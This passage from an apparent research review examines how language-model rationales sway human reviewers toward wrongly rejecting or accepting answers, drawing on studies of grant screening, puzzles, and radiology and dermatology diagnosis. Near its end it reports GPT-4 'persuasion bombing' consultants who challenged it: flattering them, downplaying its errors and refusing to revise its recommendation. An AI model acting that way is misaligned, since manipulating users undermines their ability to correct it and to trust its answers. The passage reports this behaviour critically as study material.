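This experiment measures both false rejections and false acceptances, but only for answers that the model had put forward. People rejected 39.6% of the correct answers when they saw no rationale and 26.0% when they saw a rationale for the answer. Rationales thus reduced *r* in the formula for false rejections, the rate at which people reject correct candidates that the model endorses. The drop is about twice its standard error if we treat every decision as independent, so it is only suggestive. Rationales had no such effect at MIT Solve. False acceptances rose from 54.2% to 58.0%,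 a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Palod and colleagues nevertheless report that explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with the bare answer. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and by that definition it was highest without an explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation. Explanations made people accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, but most of the increase came from correct answers. That pattern is less alarming than the paper's summary, though a good average result doesn't help with the wrong answers that people accepted.

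Participants also seemed to learn something from reasoning that looked bad, which can be a useful warning, but they learned little from reasoning that looked good. When they found the model's full reasoning unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of its answers, and their judgments were correct 67% of the time. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87%, and their judgments were correct 56% of the time.

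A process that always includes an argument against the candidate answer will include one against correct answers too. The version with arguments on both sides had the lowest rate of false acceptances, but people who saw it rejected more correct answers than people who saw only the supporting argument (32.3% compared with 26.0%). In the common-sense experiment, ratings of correct answers also fell by about 0.7 points when people read both arguments, and the gap between ratings of correct and wrong answers narrowed.

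The drop in accuracy may be greatest for people who already know the answer. Among those who said they knew it immediately, accuracy was 80% with the answer alone and 61.5% with arguments on both sides. But few participants said this, and 61.5% could be as few as 8 correct judgments out of 13.

### Puzzles and logic questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports both the strongest claim of harm and the clearest benefit. Its title refers to explanations that make people more confident but not more accurate. The participants in all three experiments were university students or had a background in science and engineering.

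In the experiment that best separates the effect of a model's reasons from the effect of its answer, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered once on their own, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text from Claude 3.7 or a heatmap showing which parts of the image affected the model's choice. Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation left accuracy nearly unchanged, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

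Cohen and colleagues separately analyzed 206 trials in which a participant had initially disagreed with the model. When the model was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time after seeing its answer and equally often after seeing the explanation, so the explanation showed no persuasive effect. However, the sample was small, the figure combines text with heatmaps, and people who have just answered the same puzzle twice may not want to change their minds again.

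In a separate experiment, 100 people worked on ten puzzles each, with different kinds of help depending on their group. The models were wrong on four of the puzzles. On those, people who saw Claude's explanations rejected its wrong answer and found the right one only 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw another model's probabilities for every option. An earlier analysis presented this as strong evidence that explanations make people worse at catching errors (p < .001). But that analysis gave the same test statistic for error-catching as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably wrong. It also included people without AI help and a simulated decision rule among the groups.

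In the revised analysis, from November 2026, accuracy does not differ detectably between the kinds of AI support (p = .055). This doesn't show that the two displays were equally good, and the gap of 21 percentage points is large. But the explanations may not have caused the gap. The two groups saw answers from different models on different sets of puzzles, so one group's wrong answers may have been easier to spot. A list of probabilities also shows people which option the model ranked second, and that may have been the right one. Comparing explanations with probabilities also doesn't show what explanations add to a bare answer.

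The pattern was different for the logic questions, which came from the law school admission test (LSAT). Eighty people answered ten questions each, and the model was again wrong on four:

| Shown with the model's answer | Overall accuracy | Chose the right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by human experts | 55.5% | 36.2% |
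| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people most, whether the model was right or wrong. Participants caught 38 of 80 wrong answers when they saw the explanations and 22 of 80 when they saw only the answer. We would expect explanations to lower that number if fluent reasons simply persuaded people.

One likely reason is that the researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 for a short explanation of every option, including how each related to the argument in the question. If participants saw all of these explanations, they could compare the options rather than read a case for one of them. Another is that the question and the explanation were both short and on the same screen, so they were easy to compare.

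The results for expert explanations are mixed. Cohen and colleagues took these explanations from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explaining the recommended answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. In the later experiment, people who saw the explanations caught somewhat more errors than people who saw only the answer. With 20 people in each group, that difference may be due to chance. The earlier experiment also showed everyone the AI's confidence, so its baseline group had more information.

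Neither of the last two experiments measures false rejection directly, because someone who follows the model to a wrong option may never have considered the right one. Only the experiment with repeated answers recorded what people thought before they saw the model's choice.

### What reasons add to a wrong verdict

Three of these papers give results for a wrong verdict both with and without reasons:

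| Experiment | Measure | Verdict alone | With reasons | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues, headlines | Belief in true items called false (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.36 | Movement towards false rejection |
| Danry and colleagues, trivia | Belief in true items called false (1–5) | 2.43 | 2.25 | Movement towards false rejection |
| Danry and colleagues, headlines | Belief in false items called true (1–5) | 2.39 | 2.64 | Movement towards false acceptance |
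| Palod and colleagues | Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 58.0% | False acceptance |
| Cohen and colleagues, repeated puzzles | Right answers chosen | 33.7% | 33.7% | Resistance to a wrong answer |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | Right answers chosen | 27.5% | 47.5% | Resistance to a wrong answer |

Only the first two rows concern a model that wrongly rejects something true. Their shifts are modest compared with the effect of the label, and the text came from a model that is now several generations old. They show that people can be argued out of the truth even when a bare verdict has already had most of the effect. We can't tell from them how many reviewers would change their decision, because a quarter-point shift matters only for those near the line between accepting and rejecting. Reviewers of borderline proposals are often near that line, which may be one reason rationales had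 a larger effect on subjective rejections at MIT Solve.

For true headlines, explanations raised belief by about 0.15 points when the model's label was right and lowered it by 0.25 when the label was wrong. If those rough estimates hold, explanations raise the average rating of true headlines as long as the model labels more than about 63% of them correctly. Most current models would easily exceed that, but people would still believe the mislabelled true headlines less than they would with a bare label.

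How easily people could check the reasons may explain much of the variation, as in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. People judging headlines had nothing on the screen to check the reasons against, and the science problems were too hard for most participants to solve. In those experiments, the estimates suggest that explanations made wrong verdicts more believable, though not always by a detectable amount. Explanations helped with the logic questions, where readers could see all the relevant evidence. The visual puzzles were also fully visible, but explanations of them changed nothing, perhaps because it is hard to match a verbal description to a grid of shapes.

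By this reasoning, the soil-sensor proposal falls between the headlines and the logic questions, because the text that refutes the objection is in the same document but not a few lines up on the same screen.

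## Why might reasons to reject be harder to resist than reasons to accept?

At MIT Solve, GPT-4's reasons for failing submissions on subjective grounds led to more rejections, while its reasons for passing submissions had no effect. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, arguments that a headline was false changed belief no more than arguments that it was true. So if reasons to reject are harder to resist, that isn't the case in every setting.

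Part of the difference at MIT Solve may be that most screeners already agreed with recommendations to pass, so few were left to persuade. When screeners saw a recommendation to pass without a rationale, 88% passed the submission. When they saw a subjective "fail" without a rationale, 56% still passed the submission, and adding a rationale persuaded about a fifth of those to fail it. If the rationales for passing had been equally persuasive, they would have raised the pass rate by only two or three points, which could easily have gone undetected in the experiment.

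Several theories nevertheless predict a real asymmetry. Others predict only that a well-written rationale will be persuasive, whichever way it argues.

### One flaw is enough

A reviewer can justify rejecting a proposal for one fatal flaw, but not funding it for one good feature. Under MIT Solve's rules, for example, a submission that failed any of the five criteria was rejected. A model that invents one defect can therefore get a proposal rejected, but inventing one strength usually won't get a flawed proposal accepted, because its real flaws remain.

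Suppose a model gets 3% of its comments on individual criteria wrong, equally often in either direction, and the reviewer believes all of them. A sound candidate survives only if all five comments are right:

probability of a false rejection = 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

An unsound candidate with one real flaw gets through only if the model happens to explain away that flaw, which has a probability of about 3%. The comments are equally reliable in both directions, but a sound candidate is almost five times as likely to be misjudged. (The calculation assumes independent errors. If the model makes all its mistakes on the same few applications, it will reject fewer sound ones.)

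If the one-flaw rule explains the asymmetry, the asymmetry should shrink when reviewers weigh strengths against weaknesses, and reverse when one outstanding strength is enough for acceptance, as it might be in a fund for long shots. The headline experiment fits this explanation, because headlines didn't have to pass a list of criteria and the effects in the two directions were about equal. But the experiment differed from MIT Solve in so many other ways that this is weak support. The rule also can't fully explain the MIT Solve result, because it applied to both objective and subjective criteria, but rationales increased only the subjective rejections.

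### Do negative statements seem truer?

*Negativity bias* is the tendency to give bad information more weight than equally strong good information. In *Sad, thus true*, Hilbig (2009) asked whether this bias also affects judgments of truth. People were more likely to believe that 20% of marriages end in divorce within ten years than that 80% last ten years or longer, although the statements are equivalent.

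The effect is less uniform than that example suggests. In the first study in *Negative Is True Here and Now*, 58 people in Germany judged 20 statistics, and called the negative versions true 56% of the time and the positive versions 44%. But four of the ten statements about their own country showed no bias. In later studies, the bias tended to disappear or reverse for statements about faraway countries. In the theory behind those studies, distance in time works like distance in space, so negativity bias may be weaker for a grant proposal about work years away than for a diagnosis of a patient in the next room.

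Wording also affects how believable a statement is. *Negated and thus true?* (Kern, 2022) describes follow-up research at the University of Basel in which participants found "not satisfied" more believable than "unsatisfied". Mariela Jaffé, one of the researchers, suggests that a negated statement fits more situations, since there are more ways to be not satisfied than to be satisfied. Objections to proposals are often negated too. For example, "The applicants do not sufficiently engage the community" can seem true of almost any project with less than perfect engagement, which may help to explain why subjective objections are so hard to dismiss. However, the participants in these studies judged single sentences and had no document to check them against.

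*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested for the bias in working grant reviewers. In two medical research competitions, 369 reviewers scored proposals, saw made-up scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then change their own. The table gives the average change in points, compared with reviewers who saw scores in the same range as their own.

| Reviews included | After seeing lower scores | After seeing higher scores |
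|---|---|---|
| All 723 | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| 430 with a middling first score | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| Middling scores, comparing each reviewer with themselves | −0.91 | +0.51 |

The first row fits negativity bias, but the comparison is not a fair one, because reviewers who began near the top of the scale could see only lower scores and those near the bottom could see only higher ones. Reviewers with middling scores could see either, so comparing them is fairer. Among them, the simplest estimate of the gap is close to zero. The gap is larger again in the last row, but the estimates there are imprecise.

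When reviewers saw lower scores, 85% of their comments were about the proposal's merits and faults, compared with 74% when they saw higher scores. One reviewer who had given a proposal a 5 lowered it to 3 after seeing scores of 1–3, and wrote that the applicants hadn't explained how they would control for a confounding factor. This reviewer hadn't seen any arguments, so the low scores were apparently enough to prompt a search for weaknesses. Negativity bias can therefore also strengthen a recommendation that comes without reasons, and it doesn't by itself explain what a rationale adds.

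### Do critics seem cleverer?

Harsh critics may also be persuasive because they seem competent. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile tested how competent such critics seem to readers. According to The Dish (2014), she showed 55 students excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same critic, after removing the critic's name and adjusting the wording. Readers found negative reviewers more intelligent, competent and expert than positive ones, but less likeable, according to the abstract reproduced in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*. This held even when independent judges considered the positive review better and more forceful.

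A low score can be a sign of expertise. Lane and colleagues note that earlier research found that scientists give lower scores to proposals in fields they know well. But a language model may be severe only because it was prompted to be strict.

Amabile measured what readers thought of the critic, not whether they believed the criticism or would have acted on it. In the nearest case with an AI critic, that of the Greek teachers, a harsh mark made the AI seem "less incompetent" (*The harsh verdict gets a pass*) rather than clever. If harsh criticism persuades by making the critic seem competent, a model's should become less persuasive once reviewers learn that it criticises everything. An experimenter could test this by first showing some reviewers a few of the model's harsh comments on excellent proposals.

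### What a mistake costs the reviewer

Wrongful rejections are the only failures of idea screening that are "by construction, invisible", though *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) applies the phrase to screening failures in general. A funded project that fails has a final report and a named approver. A reviewer who cares about her reputation therefore has more reason to fear approving a bad proposal than rejecting a good one.

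Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that the candidate is unsound. Let *A* be what a false acceptance costs her personally and *R* what a false rejection costs her. Rejecting is the safer choice for her when

p > R ÷ (A + R)

If *A* is four times *R*, the reviewer rejects the candidate whenever her doubt exceeds 20%. When she would accept it, her doubt is at most 20 percentage points below that threshold, but when she would reject it, her doubt may be as much as 80 points above. A false objection that raises her doubt from 15% to 25% therefore reverses her decision, while a false reassurance that lowers it from 60% to 50% does not.

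A written reason can also lower *R*, because it gives the reviewer something to cite if the applicant complains. If it halves *R*, the threshold falls to 11%, and a reviewer with 15% doubt now rejects the proposal without believing the objection any more than before. Although "persuaded" isn't quite accurate here, this would still be a persuaded false rejection as defined earlier.

The evidence that reviewers think this way is indirect. In the grant experiments, low scores influenced reviewers more than high scores did, and a passage on the management blogger Michael Roberto's site infers from this that reviewers worry more about false positives than false negatives. Embarrassment in front of colleagues is an unlikely cause, because reviewers in those experiments didn't know who the others were. However, Lane and colleagues suggest that learning others found more problems may threaten a reviewer's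 image of herself as an expert. At MIT Solve, people with ties to the organisation presumably had more at stake than undergraduates, but the effect of rationales didn't detectably differ between the two groups.

If incentives are the cause, the asymmetry should shrink or reverse when acceptance is the safe default, such as when a reviewer must defend every rejection at an appeal. In a study by Beck and colleagues, workers rejected fewer values when each rejection took more work, but they saw no reasons. A direct test would give reviewers the same rationales and vary which decision they had to defend.

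### The feeling of understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures.

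Those participants started with their own supposed knowledge, whereas a reviewer receives an explanation from someone else. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* connects the two, arguing that learners are particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that the illusion may grow when people treat a source as an authority or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva says in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that AI's explanations often create an "illusion of understanding" instead of critical thought.

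The objection to the soil-sensor proposal invites this illusion because it is about a mechanism. The reviewer reads that the applicants can't separate the effect of the device from the effect of a wet year, sees why that would matter, and feels she has understood the proposal's problem, when she has only understood why missing comparison groups are a problem in general. If rationales work this way, asking her to explain exactly how the flaw affects *this* design should make the objection less convincing to her, since she would have to describe the design and might notice the staggered start. Rozenblit and Keil's results make that plausible, but their studies tested knowledge of devices, not belief in criticism.

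*Fluency*, the ease with which people take something in, has a similar effect. People tend to treat it as a sign of truth, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Zhu and colleagues found signs that training a model on which responses people prefer makes this worse. AI raters first judged answers to school maths problems without seeing any reasoning. When they also saw a small model's reasoning, they caught 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted. After the model had been trained on people's preferences, they caught 60%. The researchers suspect that the training removed visible signs of error, although a more accurate model may also make subtler mistakes. In a small test with people, 19 undergraduates judged maths answers correctly 84% of the time without reasoning and 81% with it.

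Neither the illusion nor fluency alone predicts that reasons to reject will be harder to resist, because reasons to accept can be just as fluent and give just as strong a feeling of understanding. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that plausible explanations in favour of an answer made AI judges less likely to reject it, whether it was right or wrong. For correct answers, the rejection rate fell by about 11 percentage points. Fluent text would favour rejection only when combined with something else, such as a rule that one flaw is enough to reject a proposal.

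### The cost of checking

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer more easily. They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science. Working out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match may take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring. The coloured line in the maze experiments is similarly quick to check.

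Fok and Weld sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed this kind of check. In all five tasks where they did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 of the others, they did not, and in the remaining three, the benefit couldn't be credited to the explanations. The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld sorted the tasks, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgment.

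Fok and Weld point out that even a maze can be checked in only one direction. A valid path proves that there is a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there isn't one. This suggests a source of asymmetry in review that they don't discuss. A reason to accept is usually that the proposal contains something, such as a staggered start on page eleven, and the reviewer can turn to that page to check. A reason to reject is often that something is missing, such as a comparison group, and she has to read the whole proposal to be sure it isn't there. A single sentence from the proposal can refute the claim, but only if she finds it.

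The asymmetry should be small for objections that take seconds to check, such as a claim that the budget adds up to more than the limit. The contrast between objective and subjective rejections at MIT Solve fits this, although the two sets of submissions also differed in other ways. A cleaner experiment would attach the same false objection to the same proposal and vary only how far the reviewer must read to refute it.

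For subjective criteria, more reading may not help. Drawing on research on groups, Fok and Weld distinguish problems with a demonstrable answer from matters of judgment, where nobody can prove the others wrong. "Not good enough to send to a judge" is a matter of judgment. The screener can't refute it, so she may rely on how convincing it sounds. Lane and colleagues found that persuasive and consistent rationales were associated with more agreement.

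A model can also cause a false rejection by giving a bad reason to accept a correct proposal. Fok and Weld call this being right for the wrong reason. The recommendation is correct, but the reviewer sees that the explanation is wrong and rejects both. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, mismatched explanations raised AI judges' rejection rate for correct answers by 31 percentage points. If people react similarly, careless reasons to accept will make them reject correct proposals too.

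### When the objection gives the error away

The early hope that reasons would expose a model's errors was partly right, because a specific objection can be easier to resist than a bare verdict. If a proposal could fail in ten ways and each takes three minutes to rule out, a careful reviewer needs half an hour to check them all. If the model objects that the proposal has no comparison group, she can check that in three minutes. If the objection is false, she also has reason to doubt the verdict, since the model presumably gave its best argument.

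A verdict without reasons can also do harm that a specific objection might prevent. The grant reviewers who saw only low scores looked for weaknesses, and most proposals have some. A reviewer given one specific objection may stop looking once she has resolved it.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) points out that when a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, someone can test that reason by supplying the fact and asking again. In one example, a model choosing between films changed its answer when the researchers added the missing fact to a rejected film's profile, but not when they added an unrelated sentence of similar length. A grant reviewer could likewise paste in the paragraph from page eleven and see whether the recommendation changes. If the model still recommends rejection, its stated reason probably didn't cause the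 first rejection. If it switches, that supports the stated reason, though models also sometimes change their answers merely because a user pushes back.

Reasons did expose errors in Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, where everything people needed for checking was on the screen.

A false objection can expose the model's error or hide it, depending on how many reviewers check it. Suppose 40% of reviewers follow a wrong "reject" recommendation when it comes without reasons. Suppose also that when reasons are given, the reviewers who check them find the mistake and override the recommendation, while 85% of those who don't check follow it. If a fifth of reviewers check, 68% of all reviewers reject the good proposal, compared with 40% when no reasons are given. Giving reasons leads to fewer wrong rejections only if more than about 53% of reviewers check, which would be surprising at two and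 a half minutes per application.

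## Does expertise protect a reviewer?

An expert may not need to search a proposal to see that an objection is false. An irrigation researcher has probably seen many trials with staggered starts, and might look for one as soon as she reads that all forty farms get the sensor. But two of the experiments already described give little sign that expertise protects reviewers. The Greek teachers were marking work in their own subjects, and at MIT Solve the rationales had similar effects on experts and non-experts. In studies of doctors, however, experienced doctors usually follow wrong advice less often than beginners, though still often enough to matter.

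### Radiologists and persuasive rationales

Jiyoung Song, Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published the most relevant of these studies in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers (people who interpret scans) diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that the cases came from a Korean teaching platform and that each case's author supplied the correct diagnosis. Readers chose from a list of diagnoses, first without help and then, in a second session, with a model's suggestion and rationale.

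The team deliberately used one strong model and one weak one. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the scans and was right on 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o worked from the scans themselves and was right on 27%. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* credits the written descriptions with GPT-5's higher accuracy, but the two models also differed, so we can't tell how much the descriptions contributed.

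The main results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the number those odds are multiplied by when some factor rises by one step, so a ratio of 1 means the odds don't change.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Better rationale | Reader rejects a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better rationale | Reader accepts an incorrect suggestion | 1.71 |
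| More expert reader | Reader accepts an incorrect suggestion | 0.54 |
| More confident reader | Reader accepts an incorrect suggestion | 0.80 |

Suppose readers accept 40% of incorrect suggestions when the rationales are mediocre. The odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.71 gives odds of 1.14, which is a probability of 53%. An odds ratio of 1.71 therefore doesn't make acceptance 71% more likely. Similarly, if readers reject 20% of correct suggestions, better rationales reduce that to about 16%. (One step is probably one point on the five-point scale the team used to score rationales, but AuntMinnie doesn't give the unit.)

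If the candidate is the model's diagnosis, rejecting a correct one is a false rejection and accepting an incorrect one is a false acceptance. The ratio of 0.79 means that good rationales prevent some false rejections. But the reader usually has a diagnosis of her own. If hers is right and she gives it up for the model's, the model's argument for its own diagnosis has led her to reject a correct candidate. The ratio of 1.71 combines readers like her with readers who were wrong to begin with and replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

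In one published case, a 50-year-old woman with a lump on her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted that diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers started with a wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one, a fungal infection called mucormycosis, after reading an excellent rationale. AuntMinnie gives the readers' first diagnoses only for the fungal infection, so it's unclear whether any of the four who accepted the sarcoma diagnosis gave up a correct answer.

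The Seoul team concludes that expertise may be a safeguard against persuasive but incorrect rationales. The odds ratio of 0.54 supports a weaker claim. Applying both ratios to the invented starting point of 40% gives these acceptance rates for incorrect suggestions:

| Reader | Mediocre rationale | Better rationale | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less expert | 40% | 53% | 13 points |
| More expert | 26% | 38% | 12 points |

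On these figures, experts accept far fewer wrong diagnoses than everyone else, but a better rationale influences them almost as much. To show that expertise protects against persuasion itself, the researchers would have to find that better rationales affect experts less. They found that the model's confidence affected experts less, but neither AuntMinnie nor RT Medical mentions such a finding for the quality of the rationale.

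Every diagnosis that readers saw in this study came with a rationale, so the ratios compare better rationales with worse ones. As at MIT Solve, the researchers didn't randomise the quality of the rationales, and a wrong diagnosis that nearly fits the scan is easier to defend and more tempting to accept. If five readers used each model, about three-quarters of the incorrect suggestions came from GPT-4o, the weaker model, and the ratio of 1.71 mostly describes the effect of its rationales.

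### Diagnoses with and without reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a German team (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnoses that came with rationales to diagnoses given with almost no explanation. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, who had an average of almost 14 years' medical experience, to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked alone, and the other three each saw a different kind of GPT-4 output.

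| GPT-4's output | Accuracy compared with no model | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, briefly justified | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost none, so the last column doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that this reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Their higher accuracy with the reasoning seems to come from following correct diagnoses more often and from the model being right more often (80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it didn't). When the researchers kept only the cases where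 all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference.

Even so, this is fairly good news about experts, since adding reasons didn't noticeably increase the share who followed a wrong diagnosis. The Seoul results are compatible with that. If good rationales for wrong diagnoses persuade radiologists and poor ones make them more suspicious, the two effects can nearly cancel out on average, even though the quality of each rationale matters a great deal.

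When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses and the first was wrong, radiologists still followed it most of the time, even though a list might seem the most cautious format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and the wrong diagnoses at the top of its lists may have been more tempting than its mistakes in the other formats.

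General radiologists and specialists working on cases in their own field showed broadly similar patterns. Nearly everyone in the experiment was experienced, so it can't show how beginners would have done.

### Checking the evidence and still getting it wrong

Some experts check a model's evidence and are misled anyway. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians, 20 of whom had at least ten years of practice since their specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the choice of CORA, a system that looks up guidelines and textbooks, and the passages it cited, but no argument from CORA itself. They had to judge whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

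Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions the physician had been right and CORA was wrong:

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Kept the right answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| None supports CORA's answer | 23 | 2 |
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 8 | 15 |

The 17 abandoned answers closely resemble persuaded false rejections, because we know what each physician thought beforehand. These physicians had been told to check the evidence, and in 15 of the 17 cases they decided that a passage supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues explain that a source can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and that the physicians didn't reliably notice the difference. A grant reviewer could make the same mistake if the model quoted the sentence about all forty farms, which is real and relevant but doesn't show that the trial has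 no comparison group.

The numbers are small, and no group saw CORA's answers without citations, so some physicians might have switched even without them. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who had already decided that CORA was right may have read its sources generously, so her rating could be a result of changing her mind rather than the cause.

An older trial found that doctors can also miss a clearly visible warning sign. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose nine written cases. The possible diagnoses were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were images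 showing which parts of the patient's scan the AI had used.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a normal AI's predictions and explanations together raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased made clinicians considerably less accurate. The explanations revealed the bias, for example by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but this didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

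Jabbour and colleagues ran the trial in 2022 and early 2023 with explanations that contained no arguments, so it didn't test a language model's rationales. It does suggest that medical knowledge offers limited protection. The clinicians presumably knew that weak bones don't cause pneumonia, but to benefit from the highlighting, they also had to realise that a model looking at bones was probably giving a worthless prediction.

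### Experience without reasons to argue with

Experience also helps against a verdict without reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

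| Reader's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that tested such a tool only on cases it handled correctly would conclude that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers got more than twice as many mammograms right as beginners did, but their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower than when the suggestions were right. These readers saw no rationales, so some of the protection that expertise gave in Seoul may also have been against the model's verdict rather than its argument.

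Experience also seems to help when reviewers see written explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which explanations, some written by language models, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

Knowledge is less useful when the advice changes where people look. In a pilot study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI sometimes wrongly suggested that a mammogram showed no cancer. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they find, fell by 32 percentage points, and eye tracking recorded fewer fixations. A missed cancer is a false rejection of a real finding. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites a study of 50 mammography readers in which the six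 most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six people are too few to show that skill makes the problem worse, but their skill evidently didn't prevent it.

Expertise has a cost as well. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who dismissed the advice were more often wrong. In the formula for false rejections, experts may therefore have a higher *r* (rejecting correct candidates that the model endorsed) as well as a higher *o* (overriding its wrong rejections). Invented figures for 1,000 correct candidates show how this could work out:

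| Reviewers | o | r | Lost if the model wrongly rejects 10% | Lost if it wrongly rejects 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.3 | 0.02 | 88 | 34 |
| Experts | 0.6 | 0.06 | 94 | 67 |

The experts rescue twice as many of the candidates that the model misjudged, but they also turn down more of those it judged correctly. As the model improves, there are fewer candidates to rescue, so the experts' own mistakes come to outweigh the rescues. Real experts may have a much lower *r*, since they are also better at recognising good work. An organisation would need to measure both rates before deciding that experts were the safer reviewers.

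### Arguing with the model

A reviewer who doubts a rationale can ask the model to defend it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, examines how GPT-4 responded to such challenges. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Consultants from Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and studied GPT-4's replies when 72 of the consultants questioned its answers.

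The researchers coded GPT-4's replies using Aristotle's three kinds of persuasion. *Ethos* appeals to credibility, and included showing calculations and apologising for errors while treating them as minor. *Logos* appeals to logic, and included precise-looking figures and data comparisons. *Pathos* appeals to emotion, and included praising the consultant and writing "we", as though the two were partners. GPT-4 typically answered the first challenge with more data supporting its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies and flattery, then a wider mix of all three kinds of persuasion, but still didn't change its recommendation. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

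The number of participants is unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244. Probably 244 people did the task and 72 of them challenged the model, since 4,339 prompts would average about 18 each for 244 people but about 60 each for 72. If so, fewer than a third of these professionals questioned its answers.

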